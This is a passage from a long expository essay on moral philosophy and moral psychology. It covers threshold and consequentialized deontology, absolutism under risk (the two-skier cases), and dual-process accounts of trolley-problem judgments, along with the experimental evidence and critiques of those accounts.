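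Cook accepts that the boundaries may differ between cultures and doubts that any culture has the correct ones. This is a serious problem for a theory of what is right, because a critic who lived among people willing to sacrifice the innocent for small gains could not say that their threshold was too low. The proposal is more promising as a description of what people judge, because researchers can measure an average. But the boundaries would then be free parameters, and researchers could test the theory only on cases left out of the average.

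Other deontologists let the threshold vary with the harm the act does. Samantha Brennan, whose 1995 account Cook discusses, observes that far less must be at stake to justify punching someone on the nose than killing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology calls this "sliding scale threshold deontology". This view restricts the choice of numbers a little, since a deontologist who would permit a murder to save 50 people cannot demand 60 before permitting a punch.

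Brennan also counts a benefit only if the person receiving it has some minimum at stake, so preventing minor headaches, however many, could not justify a murder. At least one beneficiary must also have as much at stake as the victim. Cook objects that preventing a million headaches must be at least a weak reason for an act. He also imagines that removing one person's arm would save a million other people's thumbs. On Brennan's account the thumbs alone cannot justify this, but if it would also save another person's arm, the thumbs can make the difference, so a single extra person again reverses the verdict. Still, Brennan's restrictions exclude whole classes of trade-offs before anyone chooses a threshold, which an ordinary threshold formula doesn't do.

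### The additive fallacy

Weighing formulas usually assume that a feature of an act makes the same contribution wherever it appears. Shelly Kagan questioned this in *The additive fallacy* (1988). He was criticizing arguments like Rachels's about the two greedy cousins, which compare two cases that differ in only one respect. Brown describes such "contrast arguments" as pervasive in moral philosophy in *The Significance of Value Additivity*.

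The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that Kagan thought Rachels's inference works only if a feature that matters makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that feature. That assumes an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its features. *A Dilemma for Reasons Additivity* calls reasons separable if the weight each contributes can be assessed independently of the others.

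Kagan argued that contrast arguments can prove too much. One pair of cases might suggest that killing is no worse in itself than letting die, while another suggests that it is far worse. If both pairs are good evidence, killing both is and is not worse in itself. He also asked why the effects of different features should be added rather than, for example, multiplied. Cutting a patient open is seriously wrong without consent and normally fine with it. If consent subtracted a fixed amount of wrongness, a doctor who got a patient's consent to something harmless could use it to offset some of the wrong of breaking a promise. It is more natural to think that consent cancels the wrong of cutting, as multiplying by zero would, and has no effect where there is no wrong to cancel.

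Whether the features that make an act wrong add or multiply can change the verdict. Suppose that wrongness has a numerical measure and that each life saved can outweigh one unit of it. Letting someone die scores 2 as a side effect and 5 as a means, and killing someone as a side effect scores 6. If the features add, making the death a means always adds 3, so killing as a means scores 9 and saving ten lives would justify it. If they multiply, making the death a means always multiplies the score by 2.5, so killing as a means scores 15 and saving ten lives would not justify it.

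Even when contributions do add up, a contrast argument can fail to reveal them. If two acts score 15 and 20 and each would save ten lives, both are wrong. Someone who compares only the verdicts will conclude that the feature that distinguishes the acts makes no difference.

Kagan's point still allows a weighing formula. In *The Structure of Normative Ethics* (1992), he himself treats an act's moral status as a function of several factors, and a function need not be a sum. But letting factors interact adds free parameters. For five features that are each present or absent, an additive formula needs six numbers (a starting value and one for each feature). If every pair of features can also interact, it needs 16. If every combination can have its own value, it needs 32, and it predicts nothing about a combination that nobody has judged yet. A deontologist who wants a useful formula therefore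 has to say which features interact, and cannot learn that from a single pair of cases.

### Before anyone sets the numbers

A threshold theory restricts verdicts even if nobody knows where the threshold is. Someone who judged each of Ellis's 400 acts separately could permit or forbid them in 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns. A single threshold allows only 401 of these, because the verdict can change once, at any of the 400 acts, or never. It rules out permitting Act 50, forbidding Act 60 and permitting Act 70. But the 401 patterns include absolutism, which permits none of the murders, and a utilitarianism that counts only lives, which permits them all. On almost any theory on which lives matter, the verdict would change at most once, so finding at most one change in people's judgments would be weak evidence for threshold deontology.

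Once a person has given a few verdicts, the theory can predict others. Suppose she forbids killing one person to save ten and permits killing one to save twenty. If her threshold is multiplicative, R is more than 10 and at most 20. She must then forbid killing five people to save 50 and permit killing five to save 100, but either verdict is possible on killing five to save 70. If her threshold is additive, D is more than 9 and at most 19, so she must permit killing five people to save 50, for a net gain of 45. The two formulas therefore imply opposite verdicts on this case, even without an exact threshold.

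These predictions apply only to harms that share a threshold. If a deontologist can give pushing, poisoning and cutting different thresholds after seeing the verdicts, judgments about the footbridge imply nothing about the transplant. Wonnell complains of "many degrees of freedom" in deciding both which acts are constrained and when a constraint can be overridden, and warns that politicians could exploit them. In a dispute over defamation, for example, one side can say that the constraint forbids speakers to harm reputations, and the other that it forbids the government to interfere with speech. To prevent this, a threshold theory has to specify in advance which acts it constrains and which of them share a threshold. If pushing and transplanting share one, anybody who would push one man off a bridge to save twenty people should also let a surgeon kill one patient to save twenty.

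## Can a deontological theory rank all options, even risky ones?

A threshold settles conflicts between a constraint and the number of lives at stake. Some philosophers go further and "consequentialize" a whole deontological theory by turning it into a ranking of outcomes. An act is then permissible if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. The resulting theory has a consequentialist form, but these philosophers choose the ranking so that it reproduces the original theory's verdicts.

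The philosopher James Dreier published a method for this in 1993, which Brown (2011) quotes in *Consequentialize This*. The method is to take the features of an act that the theory treats as relevant "and build them into the consequences". If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence, and if the ban is absolute, it becomes worse than any amount of anything else. Portmore (2007) argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* that this works for any plausible theory. The method requires a broad notion of an outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, philosophers now usually include in an outcome everything that would be the case if someone performed the act, not only the act's later effects.

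### A ranking for the footbridge

Suppose a deontologist thinks that the bystander at the switch ought to turn the trolley and that the bystander on the footbridge may not push. Three outcomes are possible:

1. The bystander turns the trolley, and one workman dies as a side effect.
2. The bystander does nothing, and the trolley kills five people.
3. The bystander pushes a man into the trolley's path, and he dies so that five others can live.

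If only the number of deaths counted, outcomes 1 and 3 would tie, and both would rank above outcome 2. If who did what to whom also counts, the deontologist can rank the outcomes 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, which gives both verdicts. A deontologist who thinks turning the trolley is optional can rank 1 and 2 equally.

A harder case has three footbridges. Two people are each about to push a man to his death, and the bystander can stop them only by pushing a third man herself. If pushing people is bad, two pushes are presumably worse than one, so a ranking that is the same for everyone would favour her push. Most deontologists would still forbid it, so their ranking has to depend on who is choosing. Her ranking must place her own push below two pushes by other people, while a spectator's could place it above them. The usual rationale, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is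 that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves.

### Theories that resist rewriting

Brown defines a consequentialist theory as one with a single complete ranking of possible worlds, on which an act is right if and only if it brings about the best world available. A theory with a separate ranking for each person therefore doesn't count. Brown proves that a theory fits this definition only if it meets three conditions. First, what is right must not depend on who is choosing. Second, every situation must contain at least one right option. Third, if one option is right and another wrong when both are available, the second must never be right when the first is available.

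The case of the three footbridges breaks the condition about who is choosing. An absolutist theory can break the condition that something is always right, because every option may violate somebody's rights, whereas any finite set of ranked outcomes has at least one at the top. For the remaining condition, Brown uses a version of utilitarianism in which an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the best available total. Producing 80 units of well-being is wrong if the alternatives are 100 and 120, since 80% of 120 is 96, but right if the alternatives are 100 and 60. The option with 100 units is available and right both times, so a single ranking would have to put 80 both below 100 and level with it.

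Dreier and Portmore accept rankings that differ from person to person, so their disagreement with Brown about the footbridges is largely about the word "consequentialism". The disagreement about dilemmas is more substantive. Dreier thinks theories on which every option can be wrong are implausible, and so not worth rewriting. Martin Peterson would instead allow a circular ranking, in which each of three options has another above it. Brown thinks the limits are good news for consequentialists, because a doctrine compatible with every moral theory would be empty.

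### What a ranking predicts

Deontologists can easily construct a single formula like the consequentialist's, which critics contrast with deontology's list of duties. A Kantian can even adopt utilitarianism by holding that right acts are those that show respect for humanity, and that an act shows respect for humanity if and only if it maximizes pleasure. *Going Algorithmic* calls philosophers who rewrite consequentialist theories in non-consequentialist terms "deontologizers".

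The footbridge ranking does little to answer the charge that deontology predicts nothing, because it came from the verdicts, like weights adjusted to fit each case. It does imply something new if a bystander can both reach the switch and push the man. But it implies nothing about Thomson's loop, where the workman's body would stop the trolley, because that outcome is not among the three it ranks. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List 2016) identifies this limit for choices of every kind. A ranking inferred from a person's past choices can predict new choices among the same options, but not choices that involve new options.

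Portmore offers independent support for the ranking by taking it to be about which outcomes the agent ought to prefer. People have opinions about this that don't simply follow from their opinions about duty. For example, perhaps a mother ought to prefer that a rescuer save the boat with her child in it, even if the rescuer ought to save a fuller boat. We can therefore ask whether the bystander on the footbridge ought to prefer five deaths to her own push. If not, either the ranking or the verdict has to change, and the rewritten theory may no longer match the original. Many deontologists reply that she ought to prefer not to push because pushing is wrong, rather than the reverse. If they are right, what she ought to prefer is not independent evidence for the ranking.

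### Separating what matters from how much

Dietrich and List (2017) propose a different format in *What Matters and How it Matters*. They represent a moral theory by a list of the properties that are relevant in each situation and a weighing relation, which determines which sets of properties outweigh which others. Let N(x, K) be the set of relevant properties that option x has in situation K. Then x is permissible in K if

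N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every available option y

where ⊵ means "outweighs or ties with".

The relevant properties can include an option's relation to its alternatives. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite dinner guest never takes the largest piece of cake. Offered a large, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take the medium one, but if offered only the medium and the small, the guest must take the small one. No ranking of the three pieces gives both verdicts, but both follow if the relevant property is whether a piece is the largest on offer. A philosopher could also get a ranking by treating "the medium piece when there is a large one" as a separate option. But if every option can occur in only one situation, any set of verdicts will fit some ranking, and that ranking will only restate the verdicts.

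Dietrich and List apply their format to a case by Bernard Williams, in which an army captain is about to kill ten innocent people but offers to spare nine if a visitor named Jim kills the tenth. Dietrich and List write out a consequentialist theory and an absolutist one. The table adds a threshold theory, with a weight chosen for illustration, and a version of the case with 30 captives.

| Theory | What matters | How it matters | 10 captives | 30 captives |
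|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Number of deaths | Fewer is better | Jim must kill one | Jim must kill one |
| Absolutist | Number of deaths, and whether the chooser kills | Not killing always wins, then fewer deaths | Jim must refuse | Jim must refuse |
| Threshold | Number of deaths, and whether the chooser kills | Killing counts as 20 extra deaths | Jim must refuse | Jim must kill one |

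Consequentialists and absolutists disagree about what matters, while absolutists and threshold deontologists disagree only about how much weight it carries. A researcher who wants to know which theory a person holds can therefore vary who does the killing to find out what matters to that person, and vary the number of captives to find out how much weight they give it.

The format also allows a theory to be tested on new cases, because the theory must give the same verdict on any two choices whose options have the same relevant properties. Neither deontological theory in the table distinguishes the switch from the footbridge. If a theorist adds the property of killing someone as a means, the theory must also treat the transplant like the footbridge. Dietrich and List make the same point about predicting people's choices. A model that explains someone's past choices by the options' relevant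 properties will predict new choices correctly if the person keeps responding to those properties in the same way.

Adding a property to rescue a theory can be legitimate. Dietrich and List discuss someone who can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. Suppose these options produce 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 units of well-being, respectively. Many people would choose the 10,000 over the one and the billions over the 10,000, but the one over the billions, so their choices form a cycle. Dietrich and List account for this cycle by adding the property of being disrespectful. An option is disrespectful if somebody would lose very much more by it than anyone would lose by some alternative. Helping the billions is disrespectful when, and only when, the dying person could be cured instead. A theory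 that ranks disrespectful options below all others, and ranks the rest by total well-being, yields all three choices. It also implies that the 10,000 should get the help when all three options are available, which the three choices did not settle. Someone who would cure the young person in that case is therefore not following the theory.

How strict the format is depends on which properties it admits. Dietrich and List prove that if "being this option in this situation" can be a relevant property, the format can represent every possible pattern of verdicts. They conclude that a theorist must decide which properties are candidates before asking whether a theory fits, but the format does not determine which ones. Two theories with different relevant properties can also give the same verdicts in every case, so even a perfect fit would not show why the acts are right.

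### Two skiers

Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, and the bystander knows that the trolley will kill five people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that principles drawn from such cases are hard to extend to acts that carry only a risk. If it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, it may also be wrong to do anything with a tiny chance of killing one, including driving a car. Absolutists can avoid this conclusion by ignoring small enough chances of breaking a duty, a strategy that Barrington (2022) examines in *Deontological decision theory*.

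Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) raised a problem for this strategy in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. Nobody can be sure whether he is doing it on purpose or has no idea that the people are there. If he is doing it on purpose, shooting him is a legitimate defence of the ten. If he doesn't know about them, he is innocent, and an absolutist forbids killing him.

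Suppose an absolutist forbids any act with more than a 5% chance of killing an innocent person, and there is a 4% chance that this skier is innocent. A rescuer may then shoot him. On the next slope a second skier threatens ten other people, and the chance that he is innocent is also 4%, whatever is true of the first. She may shoot him too. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − (0.96 × 0.96) = 0.0784

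or 7.84%, which is over the limit. So she may shoot either skier but not both, even though shooting both consists of nothing but the two permitted acts. A lower limit doesn't help. If it were 1%, two acts at 0.6% each would together carry a risk of about 1.2%.

### Judging plans, or judging person by person

An absolutist can accept this result and apply the limit to plans as well as acts. The rescuer then may not carry out a plan to shoot both skiers, so she can shoot only one and must let the other avalanche kill ten people. But two rescuers who acted independently could shoot one skier each and save all twenty. As with the additive threshold, the verdict depends on how someone groups the acts. Large institutions would also exceed the limit. If each criminal conviction had a 1% chance of being mistaken, a court that applied a 5% limit to its work as a whole would have to stop after five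 convictions, since a sixth would bring the risk of punishing at least one innocent person to almost 6%.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2019) reject the joint calculation in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*. They argue that constraints protect individual people, not collections of them. Each skier has a 4% chance of being an innocent victim, and shooting one doesn't strengthen the other's claim not to be shot. Nobody has a 7.84% chance of being wrongly killed. The rescuer may therefore shoot both, and the court may keep convicting people.

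The drawback is that the constraint no longer limits the total risk. If there were 100 such skiers, shooting them all would have a 98% chance of killing somebody innocent, and would kill four innocent people on average. Similarly, an act that exposed each of 1,000 innocent people to a 1% risk of death would pass the test, although it would kill ten of them on average, while an act that exposed one person to a 6% risk would fail. A deontologist could say that the duty of beneficence counts against exposing the 1,000 people, but would then have to weigh that duty against the act's benefits. The original problem also returns when the risks fall on the same person. If two acts each have an independent 4% chance of killing the same innocent bystander, his risk from both is 7.84%.

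### Discounting duties by their probability

Decision theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. Lazar suggests in *Duty and Doubt* that deontologists have been slow to use it because it looks like consequentialist reasoning, and argues that its central principles should not put them off. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls his interest in consequentializing "purely instrumental", because a consequentialized deontological theory can be applied to cases with imperfect information.

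Suppose the duty not to kill an innocent person weighs as much as 100 lives, and killing a murderous skier to stop him breaks no duty. A 4% chance that the skier is innocent then counts for 4 against shooting him, and the ten lives saved count for 10 in favour. With two such skiers, each threatening ten different people, the totals are 8 against and 20 in favour, so the rescuer may shoot both. If each act is permissible by this calculation, doing both is too, because the weights on each side add up.

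Here the ranking does predict something new if it has numerical weights. We could get the figure of 100 entirely from cases without risk, by asking how many lives a person must save to justify killing an innocent person for certain. The figure then implies that a person should refuse to shoot a skier who threatens ten people once the chance that he is innocent exceeds 10%, so someone who already refused at 1% would not be following this theory.

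Absolutists can't accept the calculation with a finite weight, because it permits killing someone who is certainly innocent to save 101 others. With an infinite weight, even a one-in-a-billion chance of killing an innocent person outweighs any finite benefit, so driving is forbidden again.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue in *Axiological absolutism and risk* that orthodox expected utility theory can accommodate a kind of absolutism on which no number of mild headaches can outweigh a life. This is possible if the total badness of headaches approaches a limit. For example, if a death has a badness of 1, n headaches together could have a badness of n / (n + 1,000,000), which is always less than 1. Saving a life for certain is then better than preventing any number of headaches, but a 0.1% chance of saving a life is only about as good as preventing 1,000 headaches.

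On this scale, preventing 100 million headaches is better than a 99% chance of saving the life, so saving the life has absolute priority only when the rescue is certain. The badness of one more headache also depends on how many other people have one, including people the choice doesn't affect. Barrington argues that this dependence is hard to avoid. Given modest further assumptions, nobody can consistently hold both that some amount of one good beats any amount of another and that unaffected people are irrelevant when comparing outcomes.

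Deontologists also have to decide what to multiply by the probabilities. Lazar (2019), in *Deontological Decision Theory and the Grounds of Subjective Permissibility*, distinguishes discounting verdicts from discounting the reasons behind them. One principle that discounts verdicts requires agents to minimize expected wrongness. Suppose the rescuer's shot will bring the snow down on her and kill her. Most deontologists would say that she need not sacrifice herself, so holding her fire has an expected wrongness of zero. Shooting has some chance of being wrong, so the principle forbids her to give her life for the ten even if the chance that the skier is innocent is only one in a million.

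Discounting reasons avoids this result, because the ten lives still count in favour of shooting. But if she simply adds up the reasons, ten lives outweigh her own and the sacrifice becomes compulsory. Ranking the two options equally would make it optional only until an eleventh person in the avalanche's path broke the tie. Portmore describes a theory that uses two rankings. One counts only the well-being of other people, and the other counts everyone's but multiplies the agent's own by ten. An act is permissible unless some alternative beats it on both rankings. If all the lives are equally good and the risk to the skier is negligible, the rescuer may choose either option as long as no more than ten people are in danger. With eleven, she would have to die for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concedes that the multiplier of ten seems arbitrary.

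## Do two mental processes explain the pattern of judgments?

Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks that two distinct kinds of mental process produce ordinary people's moral judgments, and that they can give conflicting answers to the same case. One is an automatic emotional response that makes certain harmful acts feel wrong. The other is a controlled weighing of costs and benefits. On this dual-process account, people's verdicts come from neither a single set of rules nor a single ranking of the kind philosophers use when they try to consequentialize a theory.

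Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, calls disapproval of killing one person to save several "characteristically deontological" and approval "characteristically utilitarian". These labels describe only the verdict, so someone who refuses to push the man off the footbridge gives a characteristically deontological judgment even if she has never thought about duties. Greene claims that an alarm-like emotional response drives the deontological verdicts and cost-benefit reasoning the utilitarian ones.

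This would explain why people judge the switch and footbridge cases differently even though the outcomes are the same. Cost-benefit reasoning favours saving the five in both cases. The thought of pushing a man to his death sets off a strong alarm, which usually overrides this reasoning, while the thought of throwing a switch sets off a weak alarm or none. People could then judge the cases differently without having a principle that distinguishes them. Greene also uses the theory to argue against deontology as an account of what is right, but that argument works only if the psychology is correct.

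### Brain scans and response times

Greene and four colleagues published the first test in 2001. In each of two experiments, nine people answered 60 dilemmas while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The switch and footbridge cases alone would have given too noisy a signal, so the researchers used a larger set of moral dilemmas and sorted them into personal and impersonal ones. A dilemma was personal if the act would cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat. Personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge, produced more activity in regions that researchers then associated with emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex, while impersonal dilemmas, such as the switch, produced more in regions associated with working memory.

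Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that these results compare different dilemmas rather than different answers, so they don't show that people who approved of a push used different parts of the brain from people who condemned it. The regions also have more than one function. The supposedly emotional ones belong to a network that is active when people's minds wander, and a 2018 study linked its activity to how much detail people were holding in mind, not to the emotional tone of the experience.

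A second scanning study, in 2004, did compare brain activity between different answers. Its dilemmas included one in which killing a crying baby would save a group of townspeople. When people approved of such acts, they had more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which researchers associate with abstract reasoning and self-control. But a region associated with emotion was also more active. Greene and his colleagues accepted that this ruled out a simple division between cognitive utilitarian judgments and emotional deontological ones.

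The 2001 study also measured how long people took to answer. They took longer to approve of personal harms than to condemn them, as they might if they first had to overcome an emotional reaction. In 2009 McGuire and three colleagues reanalysed the times and found that the difference disappeared when they excluded a few dilemmas. The harm in these dilemmas had no good utilitarian rationale, so nearly everyone condemned it quickly. Greene agreed that the difference was an artifact.

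Even a real delay would have been hard to interpret. Quinlan and Cohen object that Greene's team never specified how the two processes compete, so it is unclear why the theory predicts a delay for only one answer. If people answer as soon as the faster process finishes, the slower one cannot interfere. If they wait for both, condemning the act should take as long as approving of it.

### Distracting and hurrying people

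Scans can show only that brain activity and judgments are correlated. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* explains that Greene and his colleagues looked for evidence of causation by interfering with people's reasoning. In a 2008 study, 82 participants judged dilemmas while digits scrolled across the screen, and pressed a key whenever they saw a 5. The dilemmas were "high-conflict" ones, in which a harmful act has a clear utilitarian rationale and people disagree about it. The digit task slowed utilitarian judgments by about 0.75 seconds and did not slow deontological ones. However, the theory had also predicted that the task would make utilitarian judgments less common, and it did not.

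Greene also divided the participants by how often they gave utilitarian answers. Without the digit task, participants who often gave utilitarian answers were faster when giving them than when giving other answers, and participants who rarely gave them were slower. He suggested that some additional process speeds up habitual utilitarians. A simpler explanation is that people take longer to give an answer that is unusual for them, which could happen as easily with one process as with two. This explanation would also fit another team's finding that the slowest answers were refusals to act in impersonal dilemmas, where most people would act.

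Later experiments gave mixed results. In one, people who had to remember a pattern of dots were less willing to kill one person to save five, but no less willing to kill one to save 500. This seems to support Greene, since the benefit of saving 500 is obvious without much thought, but the number of people saved affected only participants who were under heavy load or short of time. The distracted participants were therefore the ones who responded to the consequences. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports much larger experiments, with over 1,400 participants in total, in which neither time pressure nor a distracting task changed how often people gave utilitarian answers.

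Two recent meta-analyses combine many such experiments. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) pooled 68 studies, with 14,003 participants in total, in which researchers distracted, tired or hurried people, or encouraged them to think. The average effect was in the direction Greene predicts, but it was only 0.06 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The effect was 0.05 for high-conflict personal dilemmas, which Greene considers the best test. Correcting for missing studies with unfavourable results reduced the overall effect to about zero. In studies that had confirmed that the distraction or other manipulation worked, the effect was 0.11 and statistically significant.

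*Intuitive deontology?* (2025) covers 139 studies and finds a significant effect. Relying on intuition multiplied the odds of a deontological judgment by 1.18. If 50% of people gave deontological answers after reflection, about 54% would do so intuitively. Rehren's 0.06 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.11, so the two meta-analyses' estimates are closer than the difference in significance suggests. Both effects are much smaller than the gap between the switch and footbridge cases, which was 30 percentage points in Awad and colleagues' survey and 78 in Hauser's. If deliberation explained most of that gap, disrupting deliberation should change judgments more than this, unless nearly all the disruptions were too weak.

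### First answers and second thoughts

Bago and De Neys tested whether people reach utilitarian answers by correcting deontological ones. They asked participants to immediately give the first answer that came to mind, then think the dilemma over and answer again. According to Quinlan and Cohen, both answers were utilitarian in about 74% of cases and both were deontological in about 10%. In about 11%, the first answer was deontological and the second was utilitarian. So nearly nine in ten of the final utilitarian answers followed a first answer that was also utilitarian.

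These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that utilitarian judgment normally requires slow correction. About half of the deontological first answers changed on reflection, compared with about one in sixteen of the utilitarian ones, which fits Greene's theory. But the same asymmetry would appear if most participants favoured saving the larger group and some of their hurried answers were slips.

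De Neys now defends a hybrid model, in which both kinds of answer can be intuitive. The stronger intuition determines the first answer, and the closer the two are in strength, the more likely people are to change their minds when they reflect. Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025), in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, tested this model on 102 university students, who had to remember a simple or a complicated pattern of dots. Each of four dilemmas had two versions. In the action version, students decided whether to sacrifice one person to save five. In the omission version, they decided whether to stop a friend who was about to do so.

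Students with the complicated pattern made more utilitarian choices in the action version, the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts. The pattern made no difference in the omission version. Zheng and colleagues suggest that thinking about one's responsibility for causing harm takes effort, so distracted people do less of it. In a second experiment, 100 participants chose between a family member and a larger group, and heavy load made them more likely to favour the group. With samples this small, the results could easily be chance variation of the kind that the meta-analyses average out. But *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* also links reflection to deontological considerations, which gives some reason to doubt that deliberation always favours the utilitarian side.

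### Patients with brain damage

Brain damage has had much larger effects than distraction. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and his colleagues tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for emotional responses. Greene reports that in high-conflict dilemmas these patients made about five times as many utilitarian judgments as the comparison participants. Measurements of skin sweating confirmed that the patients had weak emotional responses. Several other teams have since found similar results in patients with damage to this region. These results are what we would expect if an emotional alarm normally stops people from approving of a push and the damage weakens that alarm.

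It is less clear that the patients were reasoning as utilitarians. *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement*, a set of course notes, reproduces one of the dilemmas. Terrorists are going to kill a group of hostages, including the participant and eight children. One terrorist offers to let the participant and the children escape if the participant first kills another hostage, who will die the next morning anyway. Someone could accept the offer to save their own life, and some deontologists would permit the killing because the victim loses so little.

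Critics also argued that the damage included an area that Greene had associated with utilitarian reasoning, so the patients should have become less utilitarian. Greene replied that the important damage was to the middle of the prefrontal cortex, because it removed the emotional response and with it the conflict. Quinlan and Cohen regard this as one of several times the theory changed to fit an awkward result.

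Damage to other regions has the opposite effect. In a 2016 study, patients with damage to the hippocampus, which people need for memory and imagining events, gave far more deontological answers than healthy people. A second team found much the same in 2021, although another team had not. In 2022, researchers reported more deontological judgments among patients with damage to the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in choosing actions to achieve a goal.

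Greene relied on evidence from these patients when he revised his theory in 2023. He accepted that utilitarian judgments don't seem to be slower, and stopped describing the two processes as fast and slow. He now thinks that both responses come to mind quickly and that people need further thought to decide between them. But he still claims that the processes are distinct. One produces a feeling that the act is wrong, and the other depends on an explicit understanding of costs and benefits, which may take little effort when comparing five lives with one.

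The revision fits the evidence better than the original theory did, but results about speed and distraction no longer count clearly for or against it. The lesion studies aren't decisive either. One kind of brain damage makes utilitarian answers more common and another makes them less common, but damage could also shift a single process in either direction. The course notes define processes as distinct if the conditions that influence them don't completely overlap. The patients' answers are good evidence for two processes in this modest sense, but weaker evidence that one is emotional and the other rational.

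### Values from past reward and values from expected outcomes

In 2013, the psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed a different way to divide the processes, borrowing from the theory of reinforcement learning, which describes how people, animals and machines learn from reward and punishment. A model-free process assigns value directly to an action, based on what followed when the person did such things before. A model-based process predicts what the action would lead to this time and values it by those outcomes. *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* quotes Cushman's statement that a model-free system selects actions "without any knowledge of their actual consequences".

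A standard rule for model-free learning is

new value = old value + *a* × (reward − old value)

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the person learns. Suppose that a child starts with no feelings about pushing people, that each push earns a punishment worth −10, and that *a* is ½. After one punishment the value of pushing is −5, after two it is −7.5, and after three it is −8.75. Throwing a switch has never earned a punishment, so its value stays at zero.

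The model-based process starts from outcomes. If each death counts as −1, pushing the man leads to −1 and doing nothing leads to −5, so pushing is better by 4. The same is true of throwing the switch. Suppose people add this 4 to the value from the other process, which is 0 for the switch and −8.75 for the push. The switch then scores 4 + 0 = 4 and the push scores 4 − 8.75 = −4.75, so they approve of the switch and condemn the push. A push that saved ten people would score 9 − 8.75 = 0.25, so they would narrowly approve of it. This is the additive threshold formula from threshold deontology, with D = 8.75, although nobody in the example has reasoned about a constraint.

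The numbers are only illustrative. Cushman's theory does not specify them or require people to add the values, and whether people compromise between moral considerations at all needs separate evidence. Quinlan and Cohen criticize Cushman's theory on grounds similar to their criticism of Greene's, saying that nobody has specified when each system is active, what it will output or how the two interact.

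Cushman's version still has two advantages. It doesn't treat one process as emotional and the other as unemotional, since even a careful calculation has to attach values to outcomes. It also explains the patients with hippocampal damage more naturally, because people who have trouble imagining what an act will lead to should rely more on the value they have learned to attach to the act itself. But the simple version doesn't explain why more people think it is permissible for Oscar to turn the train than for Ned, since both throw a switch and only Ned uses a man's body to stop the train. Cushman could say that people also learn to attach values to intermediate goals, such as hitting somebody. But hitting somebody counts as part of Ned's plan and not Oscar's only if people distinguish means from side effects, so the theory would need something like Mikhail's conversion rules.

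### Three assumptions

Quinlan and Cohen have a more general objection, which is that standard experiments assume what they should test. Researchers usually infer the process from the answer. Someone who would push the man counts as having reasoned in a utilitarian way, and someone who would not counts as having reasoned in a deontological way. Quinlan and Cohen argue that this inference needs three assumptions:

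1. **Exclusivity.** People faced with a moral dilemma use only consequentialist or non-consequentialist reasoning, and never guess or ask, for example, what a virtuous person would do.
2. **Prescriptiveness.** Each kind of reasoning always leads to the same answer, so that consequentialist reasoning always favours saving the larger group.
3. **Infallibility.** People carry out both kinds of reasoning without error.

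An experiment that records only answers can't distinguish between the different ways participants might have reached them. Suppose half the participants would throw the switch and half would not. Researchers usually conclude that half reasoned as consequentialists, but all the participants might have guessed, or all might have tried to maximize lives saved and made many mistakes. Quinlan and Cohen extend the objection to statistical methods that estimate utilitarian and deontological tendencies separately, including the CNI model, because researchers using these methods also have to stipulate which answer each tendency produces.

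Greene does not need to assume infallibility, only that utilitarian reasoning makes a utilitarian answer more likely. Errors would then make the difference between groups harder to detect, but would not create one. The problem with prescriptiveness is more serious. The philosophers Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel gave a set of dilemmas adapted from Greene's to five professional philosophers, who classified fewer than half as offering a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option. We can learn little about either kind of reasoning by averaging judgments over such a set.

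Quinlan and Cohen also ask what pattern of data would make every dual-process theorist give up the theory. Greene's original version made risky predictions, for example that distraction would make utilitarian answers less common, and he changed it after some of them failed. The revised version could still fail, for instance if damage that dulled people's emotions reliably made them more deontological. But that result would count against the theory only if theorists had said beforehand which process the damaged region belongs to, because otherwise they could reassign the region to the other process.

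### A single process with a bias

Cohen and his colleagues have developed a rival called psychological value theory. On this theory, people facing a dilemma try to identify the option they value more, as they would in any choice between two things. Their sense of each option's worth varies from moment to moment. They accumulate evidence until it favours one option strongly enough, so choices between options of similar worth are slower and less consistent.

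A simplified version shows how one process could treat the switch and the footbridge differently. A marker moves one point at a time along a line numbered from 0 to 20. The person acts if it reaches 20 and refuses if it reaches 0. Because five lives are worth more than one, each step has a 55% chance of going up and a 45% chance of going down. A marker that starts in the middle, at 10, ends in action about 88% of the time. One that starts at 3 ends in action only about 46% of the time, even though the lives have the same value in both cases. Quinlan and Cohen explain the footbridge as a starting bias towards inaction, which reflects how bad it would be to push somebody by mistake.

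Quinlan and Cohen apply the same idea to a 2018 experiment in which participants thought that five mice were about to receive an electric shock, and could press a button to divert it to a single mouse. Only 16% let the five mice be shocked, compared with 34% of those who only read about the situation. The experimenters described this as a difference in how often people made deontological decisions. Quinlan and Cohen think a shift in bias would explain the difference without any deontological reasoning.

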